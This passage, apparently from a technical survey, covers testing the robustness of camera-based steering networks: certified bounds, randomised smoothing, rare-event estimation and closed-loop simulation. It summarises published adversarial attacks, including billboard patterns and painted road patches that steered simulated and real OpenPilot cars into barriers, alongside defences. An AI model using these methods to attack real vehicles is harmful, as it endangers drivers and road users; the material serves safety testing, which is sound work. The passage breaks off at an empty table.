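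But the laps don't confirm that explanation, because the team drove them at full strength. The calculation put the bias at full strength well within the tolerance, so the car should have stayed in its lane. The criterion must have missed whatever went wrong on those laps. Errors to the left and right may have cancelled in the average over the lap. The refusals were correct, but the intermediate strengths don't explain why the car failed.

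The fog result is also marginal. The tolerance depends on T, and if T had been 1.83 s instead of 1.85 s, the bias of 1.01 would have been within tolerance. A change that small would not reverse the low-sun result.

A blend may also not resemble real weather of intermediate strength. Thin fog hides distant objects much more than near ones, and mixing a clear frame with a foggy one doesn't reproduce this exactly. Ghalan and colleagues had rejected a mathematical fog model that matched the simulator's images fairly well, because the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog. The natural next test, which they leave to future work, is to render fog and low sun at several intermediate strengths and drive through them.

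A steering network's error does not always grow steadily as a disturbance gets stronger, though the evidence so far comes from small networks at 20 mph in one simulator. The certificates cover only weather, not painted billboards or patterns added to the pixels.

### Averaging the output under noise

Bound propagation needs the network's weights and becomes loose in large networks. *Randomised smoothing* needs only the outputs. It replaces the network f with a smoothed version,

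g(x) = average of f(x + e),

where e is random noise with standard deviation σ on every colour value. In practice, the car would run the network on many noisy copies of each frame and steer by the average.

An attacker who changes the frame by d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, and their averages can't differ much. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, calculate by how much. Let C be the variance of the outputs under noise, and let R be the largest allowed length of d, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Then g shifts by at most

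√C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1).

Setting this equal to the tolerance ε and solving for R gives the certified radius, within which no perturbation can shift the output by more than ε:

R = σ · √ln(1 + ε²/C).

Suppose σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the outputs vary with a standard deviation of 2°, and the tolerance is 1°. The certified radius is then 0.236. Zhang and Frank's main improvement is to use the steepness G of the smoothed output as well, which lowers the largest possible shift to

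√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G.

If G is 1° per unit of length, the radius in the example grows to 0.335. That is still small for a camera image. A change of 2 steps to every colour value in a 200-by-66 image has a length of 1.56, so this certificate would cover a change of only about 0.4 steps to every value.

The median is an alternative to the average. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* that a few extreme outputs can change the average a lot. Such outputs hardly affect the median. For a perturbation of length r, the new median must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original outputs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If r is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. For normally distributed outputs with a standard deviation of 2°, the median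 can then shift by at most 1°.

According to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), smoothing needs outputs with a limited range, which predicted paths don't naturally have. Steering angles have a limited range, and Zhang and Frank use such limits to tighten their bounds further.

None of the 2026 smoothing papers tested a network that steers from camera images. Zhang and Frank predicted the rotation of handwritten digits and the age of faces:

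| Task and tolerance | Average certified radius, new method | Earlier method (trimmed average) |
|---|---|---|
| Digit rotation, 10° | 0.210 | 0.120 |
| Age, 6 years | 2.152 | 0.817 |

The larger radius for ages came with noise of σ = 0.75 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which would obscure most of a road scene. A smoothed network that gave almost the same steering command for every image would have a very large certified radius but couldn't steer a car properly. A certified radius is therefore of little use without the smoothed network's error on clean frames.

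Schumann and colleagues measured this trade-off for models that predict vehicle paths. On recordings of German roundabouts, smoothing cut one model's average error under the weakest attack from 4.99 m to 1.41 m, but raised its error without an attack from 0.12 m to 0.34 m. The errors under attack are lower bounds on the worst case because they come from particular attacks.

Averaging can also produce a wrong command from outputs that were each reasonable. If half of the noisy copies lead a network to pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, the average steers into the van. Figueiredo and colleagues group the outputs first and smooth within each group. In one simulation of a drone flying between obstacles, the original controller crashed in 36 of 100 flights, the controller with a trimmed average in 41, and the controller with grouping in 10. Their guarantee applies to each command,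 not to a whole flight.

Smoothing also takes computing time. Zhang and Frank used 5,000 noisy samples for each face. At 20 frames a second, a steering network that used as many for each frame would have to run 100,000 times a second. Fewer samples would be enough for steering alone, but the command would be noisier.

### Which images belong in the set

A bound's relevance depends on the set D it covers. If D lets every pixel change independently, images that no camera could form may alone make the bound large. For example, Neurify proved all ten images safe when the brightness of the whole image changed by up to 10 steps, but found a violation for all ten when each colour value could change by up to 10 steps independently. Both sets have the same limit per value, and the first lies inside the second.

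Ghalan and colleagues are right to reject independent pixel changes as a model of weather. But an attacker who can alter the digital image between the camera and the network can change pixels independently, because the result doesn't have to be an image a camera could produce. A proof that covers only weather doesn't cover everything this attacker can do.

A billboard is an intermediate case. With a 5 by 5 grid of coloured squares, the attacker chooses only 75 numbers, which stay the same in every frame. A proof over those 75 numbers would exclude most impossible images and might be easier than one over 39,600, but it would need an accurate model of how the billboard appears in the camera image.

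Smoothing certificates have a similar restriction. *Position* (2025) notes that they cover additive perturbations, which are changes added to the input values. A slight camera rotation causes large changes along every edge in the image, so it often exceeds the certified radius even though a person would hardly notice it.

Searching is more flexible than computing an upper bound, because it can use any image that a simulator or printer can produce. It can also find the frame and pattern that cause a failure, which an upper bound alone doesn't provide. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. The two methods are most useful when applied to the same set of inputs.

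### Reporting the gap

Given a tolerance t, the whole set is safe if U is at most t. If L is above t, the network fails, and the tester has an image that proves it. If t lies between L and U, the case is undecided. The figures in this example are invented.

| Test case | Largest deviation found, L | Proved limit, U | Verdict at 0.84° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30° | 0.70° | Safe |
| B | 0.30° | 2.10° | Undecided |
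| C | 1.20° | 2.10° | Fails |

A tester who used only the search would rate A and B as equally good, and one who used only the proof couldn't tell B from C. For B, the tester can strengthen the search to raise L, or cut the set into smaller pieces to lower U. If neither settles it within the available time, the tester should report "undecided".

Both bounds must refer to the same network, the same set and the same reference. With smoothing, this means attacking the smoothed network. A report should give:

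- L, with the number of steps and restarts, the loss, and how much the last doubling of effort added;
- U, with the method, the number of pieces and the time limit;
- the shares of safe, failed and undecided cases, so that readers can work out the range for the true failure rate;
- for smoothing, the noise level, the number of samples, the confidence level and the error on clean frames.

Zhang and Frank report that, on 82 images of digits, a gradient search first exceeded the 10° tolerance at an average of 3.4 times the certified radius. The true limit usually lies between these two radii, so the certificate may be too cautious, the search too weak, or both.

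The average ratio excludes another 18 images, on which the search found no failure up to a radius of 5.0, ten times the average radius at which it found failures on the other images. The smoothed network may be very robust on those 18 images, or the search may have missed failures within that radius. Including them would raise the average ratio to at least about 7, so the number of excluded cases should be reported with the ratio.

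On two of the 82 images, the search found a deviation larger than the tolerance inside the certified radius, once at only 0.39 times that radius. A complete proof would rule this out, but these certificates rely on a variance and a gradient estimated from random samples, at 95% confidence. Zhang and Frank attribute the two violations to errors in those estimates.

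## Estimate how often a rare large deviation occurs

Searches and proofs limit the size of the worst deviation, but they don't show how often a large one occurs. For a threshold t, the quantity to estimate is

p = P(|f(x′) − f(x)| > t),

where x is a clear frame and x′ is a copy altered at random, according to a stated distribution of perturbations or conditions.

The probability p depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the network. The invented fog network from the previous section deviates by more than 1.5° when the fog's strength is between 0.375 and 0.625. If all strengths from 0 to 1 are equally likely, p is 25%. If the fog on a road never exceeds 0.4, and all strengths from 0 to 0.4 are equally likely, p is about 6%. More samples make either estimate more precise, but they can't show which distribution fits the road.

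### Plain sampling and the 3/n rule

The simplest method is to make n independent draws, count the k failures, and estimate the failure probability p as k/n. If there are no failures, the estimate is zero, but the true probability may not be. The probability of seeing no failures in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of about 3/n.

If a test has no failures in 500 runs, the failure rate could still be 0.6%, or one run in 167. With 5 failures in 500 runs, the estimate is 1% and the exact 95% interval is 0.3% to 2.3%.

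The upper limit on the failure rate depends on the number of random draws, not on the number of possible inputs. Ghalan and colleagues call the 10^133 combinations of weather strengths on their arterial road impossible to sample. Testing all of them is impossible, but 500 random combinations without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.6% of all combinations fail. They needed a proof because such a sample would almost certainly miss the worst combination.

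Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, use plain sampling to estimate the probability that a car steered by a modified DAVE-2 stays safe for a set time in the CARLA simulator. They choose the number of runs in advance with

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²),

which ensures that the estimate is off by more than θ with probability at most γ. For an error of at most 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, this gives 738 runs. For 1 percentage point it gives 18,445.

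They apply the same formula to a different probability. Their network is Bayesian, with a distribution of possible weights instead of one fixed set. They draw weights at random and count how often the resulting command is close to the one the car would carry out. A high share indicates high confidence in the decision, but the decision could still be wrong, so only the probability from whole runs measures safety.

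### One in a million

An error of 1 percentage point is useless for a rare event, because an estimate of zero would satisfy it. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, therefore measure the error relative to p. For plain sampling, the relative error is

√((1 − p) / (n·p)),

so the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p. For a probability of one in a million and a relative error of 10%, n is about 10^8. That many samples produce 100 failures on average, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10.

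At 1,000 frames a second, one computer would process 10^8 frames in 28 hours, but it would need 190 years for 10^8 one-minute simulator runs. Plain sampling can therefore estimate a probability of one in a million for single frames but not for whole drives.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. Applied to steering, it works as follows:

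1. Draw N altered images at random and compute the steering deviation for each.
2. Find the deviation that a tenth of the images exceed. This is the first level, L₁.
3. Discard the other nine-tenths, and copy the remaining images at random until there are N again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random, many times over, and undo any change that takes its deviation below L₁. An acceptance rule keeps the copies in line with the original distribution, apart from the requirement that they exceed L₁.
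5. Find the deviation that a tenth of the new images exceed, and repeat from step 3 until the level reaches the threshold t.
6. Multiply the shares from all levels.

The product is the wanted probability because an image can exceed the threshold only if it also exceeds every lower level:

P(deviation > t) = P(> L₁) · P(> L₂, given > L₁) · … · P(> t, given > L_{K−1}).

Take the tolerance of 0.84° at 20 mph as the threshold and 1,000 images per level. The levels in this table are invented.

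| Level | Deviation | Share of images above it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12° | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.25° | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.39° | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.54° | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.69° | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0.84° | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If step 4 changes each copy 100 times, the calculation runs the network about 500,000 times. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would produce an average of 0.5 failures. The relative error of the splitting estimate is about 23% if the copies have moved far enough apart to behave like independent samples. For an event ten times rarer, splitting needs one more level, while plain sampling needs ten times as many samples.

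Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of the 500 properties tested could fail and the other 328 could not. Splitting found failures for all 172 and returned an estimate of zero for the rest. Plain sampling missed 8 of the 172, even with 10^10 samples per property. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On an image classifier with about two million weights, the two methods agreed where plain sampling was feasible.

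None of these networks steers a car, but the method suits steering well because the deviation is a continuous score, and thresholds on that score can serve as the intermediate levels.

The estimate can be wrong if each copy is changed too few times, because the images stay too similar. Webb and colleagues needed more changes for larger images and rarer events. The method also relies on moderate deviations leading towards large ones. If a few isolated images cause a huge deviation while the images around them cause almost none, the copies will probably never reach them.

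A result of zero doesn't prove that failure is impossible. Webb and colleagues stop and return zero once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, because the levels would otherwise keep rising forever when no failure is possible.

### Importance sampling and the region it misses

*Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure. The weight is the draw's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one.

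Suppose the steering is affected by a random difference in brightness, z, between the two halves of the image, and z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network steers dangerously far to the right when z exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. If the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead, half of the draws fail, and each failure gets a weight of at most 0.000013. About 540 draws then give a relative error of 10%, compared with 10^8 for plain sampling.

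Suppose the network also steers dangerously far to the left when z is below −4, which has a probability of 32 in a million. A sampler centred on 4.75 practically never draws such a value, so the tester gets an estimate of one in a million with a small standard error, while the true probability is 33 in a million. The tester can't detect this error from the sample. Steering is especially prone to it because a large deviation can be to the left or the right.

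Bai and colleagues' method locates every important failure region before sampling. An optimiser finds the most likely input that causes a failure, excludes the part of the input space that this point accounts for, and searches the rest, repeating until no failures remain. The sampler then draws from a mixture of distributions, each centred on one of these points. The method covers ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, and assumes that inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions.

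For inputs with many dimensions, finding all these points can take too much computation to be practical. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that finding them all is often unnecessary. If the network failed on the left only below −5, leaving that region out would lower the estimate by just 22%. A sampler that omits the region fails the usual efficiency criteria because a draw from there would have a very large weight, but such a draw hardly ever occurs in an experiment of realistic size.

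This argument applies only if the sampler covers the most likely failures, and a search that stops at a local peak may miss them. The same paper warns that the estimate can be too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. A tester should at least search for failures to the left and to the right separately and centre part of the mixture on each. Repeating the estimate at a lower threshold also helps, because failures there are common enough to check it with plain sampling.

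### Fifty perturbations with ten runs each

The formulas for plain sampling assume independent draws. A test of 50 perturbations with 10 runs each, the design used for *DeepManeuver*, does not produce 500 independent trials. If a perturbation that fails once tends to fail every time, its other nine runs add little information.

The effective number of independent trials is roughly

500 / (1 + 9r),

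where r is the correlation between runs with the same perturbation. It is 500 if r is 0, about 91 if r is 0.5, and 50 if r is 1. With no failures at all, the 95% upper limit could therefore be 6% instead of 0.6%.

When there are some failures, the tester can resample by cluster:

1. Draw 50 perturbations at random from the 50 tested, allowing repeats.
2. Include all ten runs of each perturbation drawn, and compute the failure rate.
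3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

Suppose 5 of the 50 perturbations fail in all ten runs and the rest never fail, so the failure rate is 10%. Treating the 500 runs as independent gives an interval of about 7% to 13%, while resampling whole perturbations gives 2% to 18%.

Resampling doesn't help if there are no failures, because every resample then has a rate of zero. In that case, the cautious choice is to calculate the upper limit with n as the number of clusters. With very few clusters, the 3/n approximation becomes inaccurate, and the exact 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For six drives without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 39%.

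What counts as a cluster depends on the claim. For a claim about one network on one road, it may be the perturbation or the drive. Ghalan and colleagues treat three laps by the same network in the same condition as a single unit. For a claim about a way of training networks, each trained network is a cluster. To check whether their difficulties on the arterial road came from one unlucky network, they trained 16 more on all four weather conditions and drove 83 laps with a stricter pass rule. None passed, but since each network counts as one trial, the true pass rate for networks trained this way could be as high as 17%.

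Frames need the same treatment, with each whole drive as a cluster. Images within a splitting run are also related, because many are copies of the same ancestor. Webb and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 30 times and based their error bars on the spread between runs.

### Robust to noise, defenceless against attack

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 229 image classifiers withstand random and deliberately chosen perturbations. The table shows three versions of one network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The random noise changes each colour value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong searches for changes that cause misclassification.

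| Training | Correct on clean images | Correct under random noise | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| With adversarial images | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The noise column covers only images that the network classified correctly without noise, while the attack column covers all images. Of those initially correct images, the adversarially trained network still classified about 55% correctly under attack.

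Two networks score above 97% under random noise but fail on every attacked image, so a high noise score is not evidence of resistance to attack in these results. However, if no perturbation within a budget causes an error, random perturbations within that budget can't cause one either. Adversarial training also improved the score under noise, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 percentage points.

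An average also doesn't show where the errors occur. The ordinary network has an average error rate of 2.36% under noise, but about 10% of the images have an error rate above 1%. Similarly, noise might often cause large steering deviations on a few stretches of a route and rarely cause them elsewhere. A tester should therefore report both the overall exceedance rate and the share of frames or road sections whose own rate is too high.

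The results also depend on the strength of the noise. When it increases from 0.03 to 0.12, the ordinary network's score falls to 47%, while the adversarially trained network's stays at 95%.

These results come from classifiers, so the percentages don't apply to steering. The gap between random and chosen changes probably does, because random changes mostly cancel out while chosen ones add up, as in the earlier example with 39,600 colour values.

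### What an attacker chooses and what varies anyway

Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may not suit tests against an effective adversary, because the closest input that causes a failure may then matter more than how common such inputs are. Failures may even have probability zero, in which case no amount of random sampling would find them.

Probabilistic guarantees for driving networks have the same limit, because they allow a small probability of failure and an attacker could find exactly those failures. *Verifying robustness of neural networks in vision-based end-to-end autonomous driving* (Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that provides such guarantees under imperceptible image changes. Ghalan and colleagues add that large physical changes, such as the loss of light at night, remain an open problem for this approach.

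Probability is still worth measuring because an attacker doesn't control everything. Someone who puts up a billboard chooses the pattern, but the light, the car's speed and its position in the lane vary. The tester can sample those conditions to estimate the probability that the chosen pattern causes a failure.

That probability depends on what the attacker can adapt. Suppose there are 100 possible billboard patterns and the sun shines half the time. One pattern causes a failure whenever the sun shines, another whenever it doesn't, and the other 98 never do. Here, d stands for the pattern and c for the conditions.

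| Who chooses the pattern | Quantity to estimate | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: it is random | P(failure) over d and c | 1% |
| An attacker, once and in advance | largest P(failure) over c, for any fixed d | 50% |
| An attacker who adapts it to the conditions | P(some d causes a failure) over c | 100% |

All three figures describe the same network. The 1% would be appropriate for accidental patterns such as dirt or shadows, the 50% for a printed billboard, and the 100% for a digital display whose owner can see the weather. Quoting only the 1% in a claim about attacks is misleading.

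The pattern that looks worst in a search looks that way partly by chance, so the search results tend to overestimate its failure rate. Suppose 100 patterns all have a true failure rate of 10%, and each gets ten runs. There is a 72% chance that at least one of them fails four or more times, for an apparent rate of at least 40%. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the pattern on one set of runs and measuring its failure rate on another.

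### How far a car would have to drive

Rare events are even harder to measure on the road. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km. Showing a lower rate at the 5% significance level would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres, or 662 years for a fleet of 100 cars each driving 100,000 km a year.

The estimate, 6.62 billion km, is ten times the average distance between fatal accidents. Over that distance, a car as safe as today's traffic would have ten fatal accidents on average, and a car twice as safe would have five. The ordinary car would still have five or fewer by chance about 7% of the time, so it would be hard to tell the two apart with a shorter test.

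The 3/n rule gives a shorter distance of about 2 billion km, but only if no fatal accident occurs. A car twice as safe as today's traffic would drive that far without a fatal accident only 22% of the time. If the steering network is retrained, the kilometres driven with the old version may also no longer count.

Lane departures are far more frequent than fatal accidents, so their rate is easier to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a car leaves its lane less than once per 10,000 km takes about 30,000 km of driving without a departure. The fraction of departures that would end in a fatal accident needs a separate estimate.

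## Run the test in closed-loop simulation

A car leaves its lane only if it carries out the wrong steering commands, so a departure rate has to come from a closed-loop test. The car's movement also changes what the camera sees, so a perturbation may do much less harm, or more, than it seems to do on recorded frames.

### What feedback does to an error

Suppose a network steers back by 2° at the front wheels for every metre the car is off centre, and corrects the car's heading strongly enough to keep it from swinging from side to side. A perturbation adds a constant steering error of 0.84°. Without correction, this error takes a car at 20 mph out of its lane in 1.85 s. With correction, the car drifts until the correction cancels the error, at 0.84 / 2 = 0.42 m off centre, and then drives parallel to the lane. An error of 2° would take the car 1 m off centre, which is outside the lane.

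The error also changes as the car moves, because the camera sees the perturbation from new angles. Von Stein and colleagues point out that a pattern computed from a recorded drive becomes less effective the further it pushes the car off its original path. But a car near the edge of the road sees views that may have been rare in its training data.

A car can also recover too late. *WIP*, by Liang, Jiao and colleagues, describes a simulation in which OpenPilot steered a car over a dirty road patch. The car moved more than 1 m sideways, far enough to enter the opposite lane, and returned after the patch. A tester who checked only its final position would have passed it.

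### Measures and procedure

The *departure rate* is the share of runs in which the car leaves its lane, or the road, at any point. The tester has to specify which boundary counts, because a car can cross the lane line and still be metres from the edge of the road.

The *distance from the original path* is the sideways gap between the car and the path it took without the perturbation. The maximum is more useful than the mean for judging whether the car had room to spare.

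The *time to departure* runs from a fixed event, such as reaching the patch, to the first crossing of the line. Its mean covers only runs with a departure, so it should be reported with the departure rate. Otherwise a pattern that forces a departure in 10% of runs after 0.6 s looks more dangerous than one that does so in every run after 0.9 s.

A test could proceed as follows:

1. Drive the scene with the object in place but unaltered, such as a grey billboard or a plain road patch. Repeat these runs, then do the same with a random pattern. The difference between the random pattern and the attack is the part that the search achieved.
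2. Choose start positions across the width of the lane and at several distances from the object.
3. Fix the stopping rule. A run might end at a collision, when the car has left the road, or at a set distance beyond the object. Add a time limit for cars that stand still, and count those runs separately.
4. Compute several perturbations and run each one several times from each start position. Leave out the runs that the search used to compute them.
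5. At every step, log the car's position, its speed, the network's command and the command that reached the wheels.
6. Report each road, direction and start position separately before averaging, and treat all runs of one perturbation as a cluster when computing intervals.

### Billboards on three roads

Von Stein and colleagues followed much of this procedure in the BeamNG driving simulator, with a DAVE-2 network steering the car. They tested six scenarios, trying to force the car off to the left and to the right on a straight road, a right-hand bend and a left-hand bend. For each combination of scenario, method and billboard resolution, they computed 50 patterns and ran each one ten times, for 27,000 runs in all.

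They compared three methods. DeepBillboard, the older one, computes its pattern from a recorded drive. An enhanced version adds random noise to the images and includes a second recorded drive. DeepManeuver runs the simulator during the search. It moves the car one step, adds the new image to its collection, and adjusts the pattern to push the steering further without undoing the errors that brought the car there. This is slower, taking 405 seconds per pattern in one setting, compared with 53 for DeepBillboard.

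The table gives the departure rates, averaged over the three resolutions. Each figure covers 1,500 runs.

| Road and intended direction | DeepBillboard | Enhanced version | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, left | 0.2% | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| Straight, right | 99.1% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| Right-hand bend, left | 8.9% | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| Right-hand bend, right | 22.8% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Left-hand bend, left | 0.5% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
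| Left-hand bend, right | 25.3% | 32.1% | 40.9% |

DeepBillboard forced the car off the straight road to the left in only 3 of 1,500 runs, while the average success rate to the right across all methods was 98.1%. Over all six scenarios, DeepManeuver averaged 47% and DeepBillboard 26%, but DeepManeuver's average was 17% for departures to the left and 76% for departures to the right.

The results table has no row for a random pattern. Since all three methods succeeded almost every time on the straight road to the right, it would be useful to know how often any unfamiliar billboard does the same.

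Further tests on the straight road show how much a pattern depends on the views it was made for. Without noise in the search, DeepManeuver forced a departure to the left in 3.4% of runs. The rate rose to 45.4% with the best amount of noise, but was only 9.4% with twice that amount. The noise keeps the pattern from relying on details of the recorded images that the next run won't reproduce. Searches that began 20 m from the billboard produced departures in 5.4% of runs, compared with 31.4% for those that began at 28 m.

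Two of these experiments appear to use identical settings, yet their departure rates are 27.2% and 31.2%. A gap of four percentage points is unsurprising with 50 patterns per setting, so smaller gaps between methods are weak evidence that the methods differ.

Von Stein and colleagues trained their network with just enough data to drive one track consistently, and they expect all three methods to do worse against a better network.

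### Averages that miss a departure

In one setting, DeepManeuver was meant to force the car off the straight road to the left, and it succeeded in 26.4% of runs. The mean angle error was −0.056, on a scale where full steering is 1 and a positive error means left, so on average the network steered further right than on the clean drive. Von Stein and colleagues noticed that unsuccessful runs on this road drifted slightly to the right, which would explain the negative mean. If the successful runs averaged 0.10 to the left, the unsuccessful ones would need to average only 0.11 to the right to produce −0.056. Someone who saw only the mean would conclude that the attack had failed, or even that it had pushed the car the wrong way.

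In another experiment, the patterns were meant to make the car hit the billboard. The car hit it in nearly every run, but the mean angle error and the mean distance from the original path stayed low because the car followed the centre line most of the way and turned only at the end.

Similar mean distances can also hide very different departure rates. On the straight road, DeepBillboard's coarsest patterns produced a mean distance of 2.18 m and a departure rate of 0.6% when aimed left, compared with 2.35 m and 99.3% when aimed right. Von Stein and colleagues describe the leftward runs as staying close to the centre line, so the 2.18 m can hardly be all sideways movement. One possible cause is comparing the two cars' positions at the same moment, which counts a car that is merely further along the road as off its path.

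Boloor and colleagues encountered this situation when searching for black lines that cause a crash. In a left-hand bend, one successful pattern made the car speed up as well as steer wrongly, which put it further along its normal route.

Their main comparison shows the effect of maximising the wrong score. They ran the same optimiser with three scores: the sum of the steering angles, the distance from the clean path, and the absolute change in steering from the clean run. The table gives the share of 600 runs in which the car entered the opposite lane, left the road or hit something.

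| Score that the search maximised | Left-hand bend | Straight road | Right-hand bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 82% | 1% | 28% |
| Distance from the clean path | 35% | 76% | 43% |
| Absolute change in steering | 99.8% | 77% | 100% |

On the straight road, searching with the sum turned up almost no harmful patterns, although they were easy to find with the other scores. The network tends to steer back after being pushed off course, and this correction cancels the original error in the sum. A run with a serious departure can therefore end with nearly the same sum as a clean run, a problem the absolute score avoids.

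The optimiser chose the patterns to cause infractions, so the percentages in the table aren't failure probabilities. A high percentage means the score guided the optimiser well.

Counting departures avoids these problems, but the count still depends on a threshold. When von Stein and colleagues tried to make the car change lanes, they counted a run as successful only if the car passed within 1 m of each target point. Just over half of the runs succeeded. With a 2 m limit, over 85% did.

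### The dirty road patch

Sato and colleagues ran most of their tests on recorded driving rather than in a simulator. They took 40 ten-second clips, half on highways and half on local roads, and attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, for a total of 80 scenarios. After every steering command, a bicycle model computed where the car would have gone, and the software shifted and rotated the next recorded frame to match. The resulting images keep the texture of a real road but become distorted and incomplete at the edges.

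The least visible patches met the lane-departure criterion in 78 of the 80 scenarios (97.5%), after 0.903 s on average. Patches at two higher visibility levels succeeded in all 80, after averages of 0.887 s and 0.886 s. These averages cover only successful runs, which hardly matters here because so few runs failed.

Patches optimised to allow for the car's movement succeeded far more often than patches of the same size optimised for random views of a single frame. With a patch area 36 m long, the success rate was 100% of scenarios when movement was allowed for and 50% when it was not. With a 12 m area, the rates were 66% and 0%.

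The start position mattered less. The team tried 27 positions, ranging from nearly the left edge of the lane to nearly the right edge, and up to a metre closer to the patch. Success rates were 98% to 100% from the centre, 93% to 94% from the far left, and 88% to 89% from the far right. Starting closer to the patch barely changed them.

These rates are based on how far the car strayed from its unattacked path, which doesn't show whether a car that started off-centre left its lane. For example, a car that starts near the right edge of a highway lane and moves 0.735 m to the left ends up roughly in the middle.

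**Simulated collisions.** The team then connected OpenPilot to the LGSVL simulator. The patch was meant to steer the car into a concrete barrier on a highway at 65 mph, and into an oncoming truck on a local road at 45 mph. The car crashed in every run, hitting the barrier after an average of 0.97 s and the truck after an average of 1.36 s. Without the patch, it never hit either one, and its largest deviation averaged no more than 0.018 m.

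The number of runs is less clear. The text describes ten runs from each of 18 start positions, or 180 per road, but a table in the appendix reports 100 out of 100. Extra repeats would add little, because the largest deviation on the highway varied between runs by a standard deviation of only 5 mm. Most of the information comes from the different start positions. If these count as a random sample, 18 successes from 18 positions are compatible with a true success rate as low as 85%. Each road also had only one patch.

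Sato and colleagues also drove a Toyota Camry with OpenPilot at 28 mph past cardboard boxes placed just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relies on the same lane detection. The collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 s before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never activated. The team suspects that Toyota set the brake to activate only when a collision is extremely likely. Cardboard also reflects radar poorly, so a real barrier might have produced a different result.

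In these trials, the team replaced the lane detection network's output with a sequence from the simulator instead of putting a patch on the road. The sequence stayed the same wherever the car went, so the trials test the steering and the safety features but rule out any recovery by the network. To test how a printed patch affects the network's output, the team pointed OpenPilot's camera at a 1:12 scale paper model of the road. With the patch, the steering command was 20° to 24.5° to the left under 12 lighting conditions, compared with 0.9° to the right without it. Sato and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not drive a real car over a real patch.

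**OpenPilot versions.** Most of the results are for version 0.7.0, from December 2019. Newly computed patches also succeeded in 90% of scenarios on version 0.6.6 and in 100% on version 0.5.9. A patch made for one version worked on another in only 63% of cases on average. The success rates may not hold for later versions, so a tester would have to compute new patches for the version in question and repeat the runs.

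### Limiting the damage after the network is fooled

Liang and colleagues found an early sign of the attack. OpenPilot's network outputs a confidence score for each lane line, and these scores dropped before the car reached the patch, while it was still driving straight. OpenPilot's response to the low scores worsened the attack's effect, because its planner then relies more on a path that the network predicts directly, and the patch had bent that path too.

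In a follow-up study, *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) used the drop in confidence to trigger countermeasures. When confidence falls below a set level, their modified OpenPilot goes back to the most confident output of the last 0.35 s, allows for uncertainty in the position of each lane line, and brakes. They simulated a car at 20 m/s (45 mph) with patches at several positions and densities. The largest displacement was 0.8 to 1.2 m with the original OpenPilot and 0.1 to 0.4 m with the modified version, which kept the car in its lane.

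Some of that gain could come from braking, since slowing from 20 to 14 m/s halves the displacement for the same steering error over the same time. But in a separate test on recorded highway images, where the speed couldn't change, the displacement still fell by 67%, mostly because of the steering.

Jiao and colleagues tested the modified system with patches designed to fool the original one. An attacker who knew about the modification could look for a patch that bends the lane lines while keeping confidence high, but they did not test this. They also give no rate of false triggers. A car that brakes hard at harmless stains creates a new hazard, so a closed-loop test of a defence also needs runs without a patch, over ordinary dirt and road repairs.

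Sato and colleagues did check clean driving when they tested five simpler defences, including image compression and blurring. Each defence reduced the attack's success rate at some setting, but at the settings that kept the car in its lane in all clean runs, the patches still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios.

### Continuous and intermittent disturbance in traffic

In the tests so far, the car only has to stay in its lane. Sahu and colleagues instead tested Transfuser and Interfuser in dense simulated traffic in CARLA, on a 1,130 m route. They blurred every camera frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, at 20 frames per second.

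| Agent | Frames blurred | Mean distance from lane centre | Route completed | Collisions | Red lights ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
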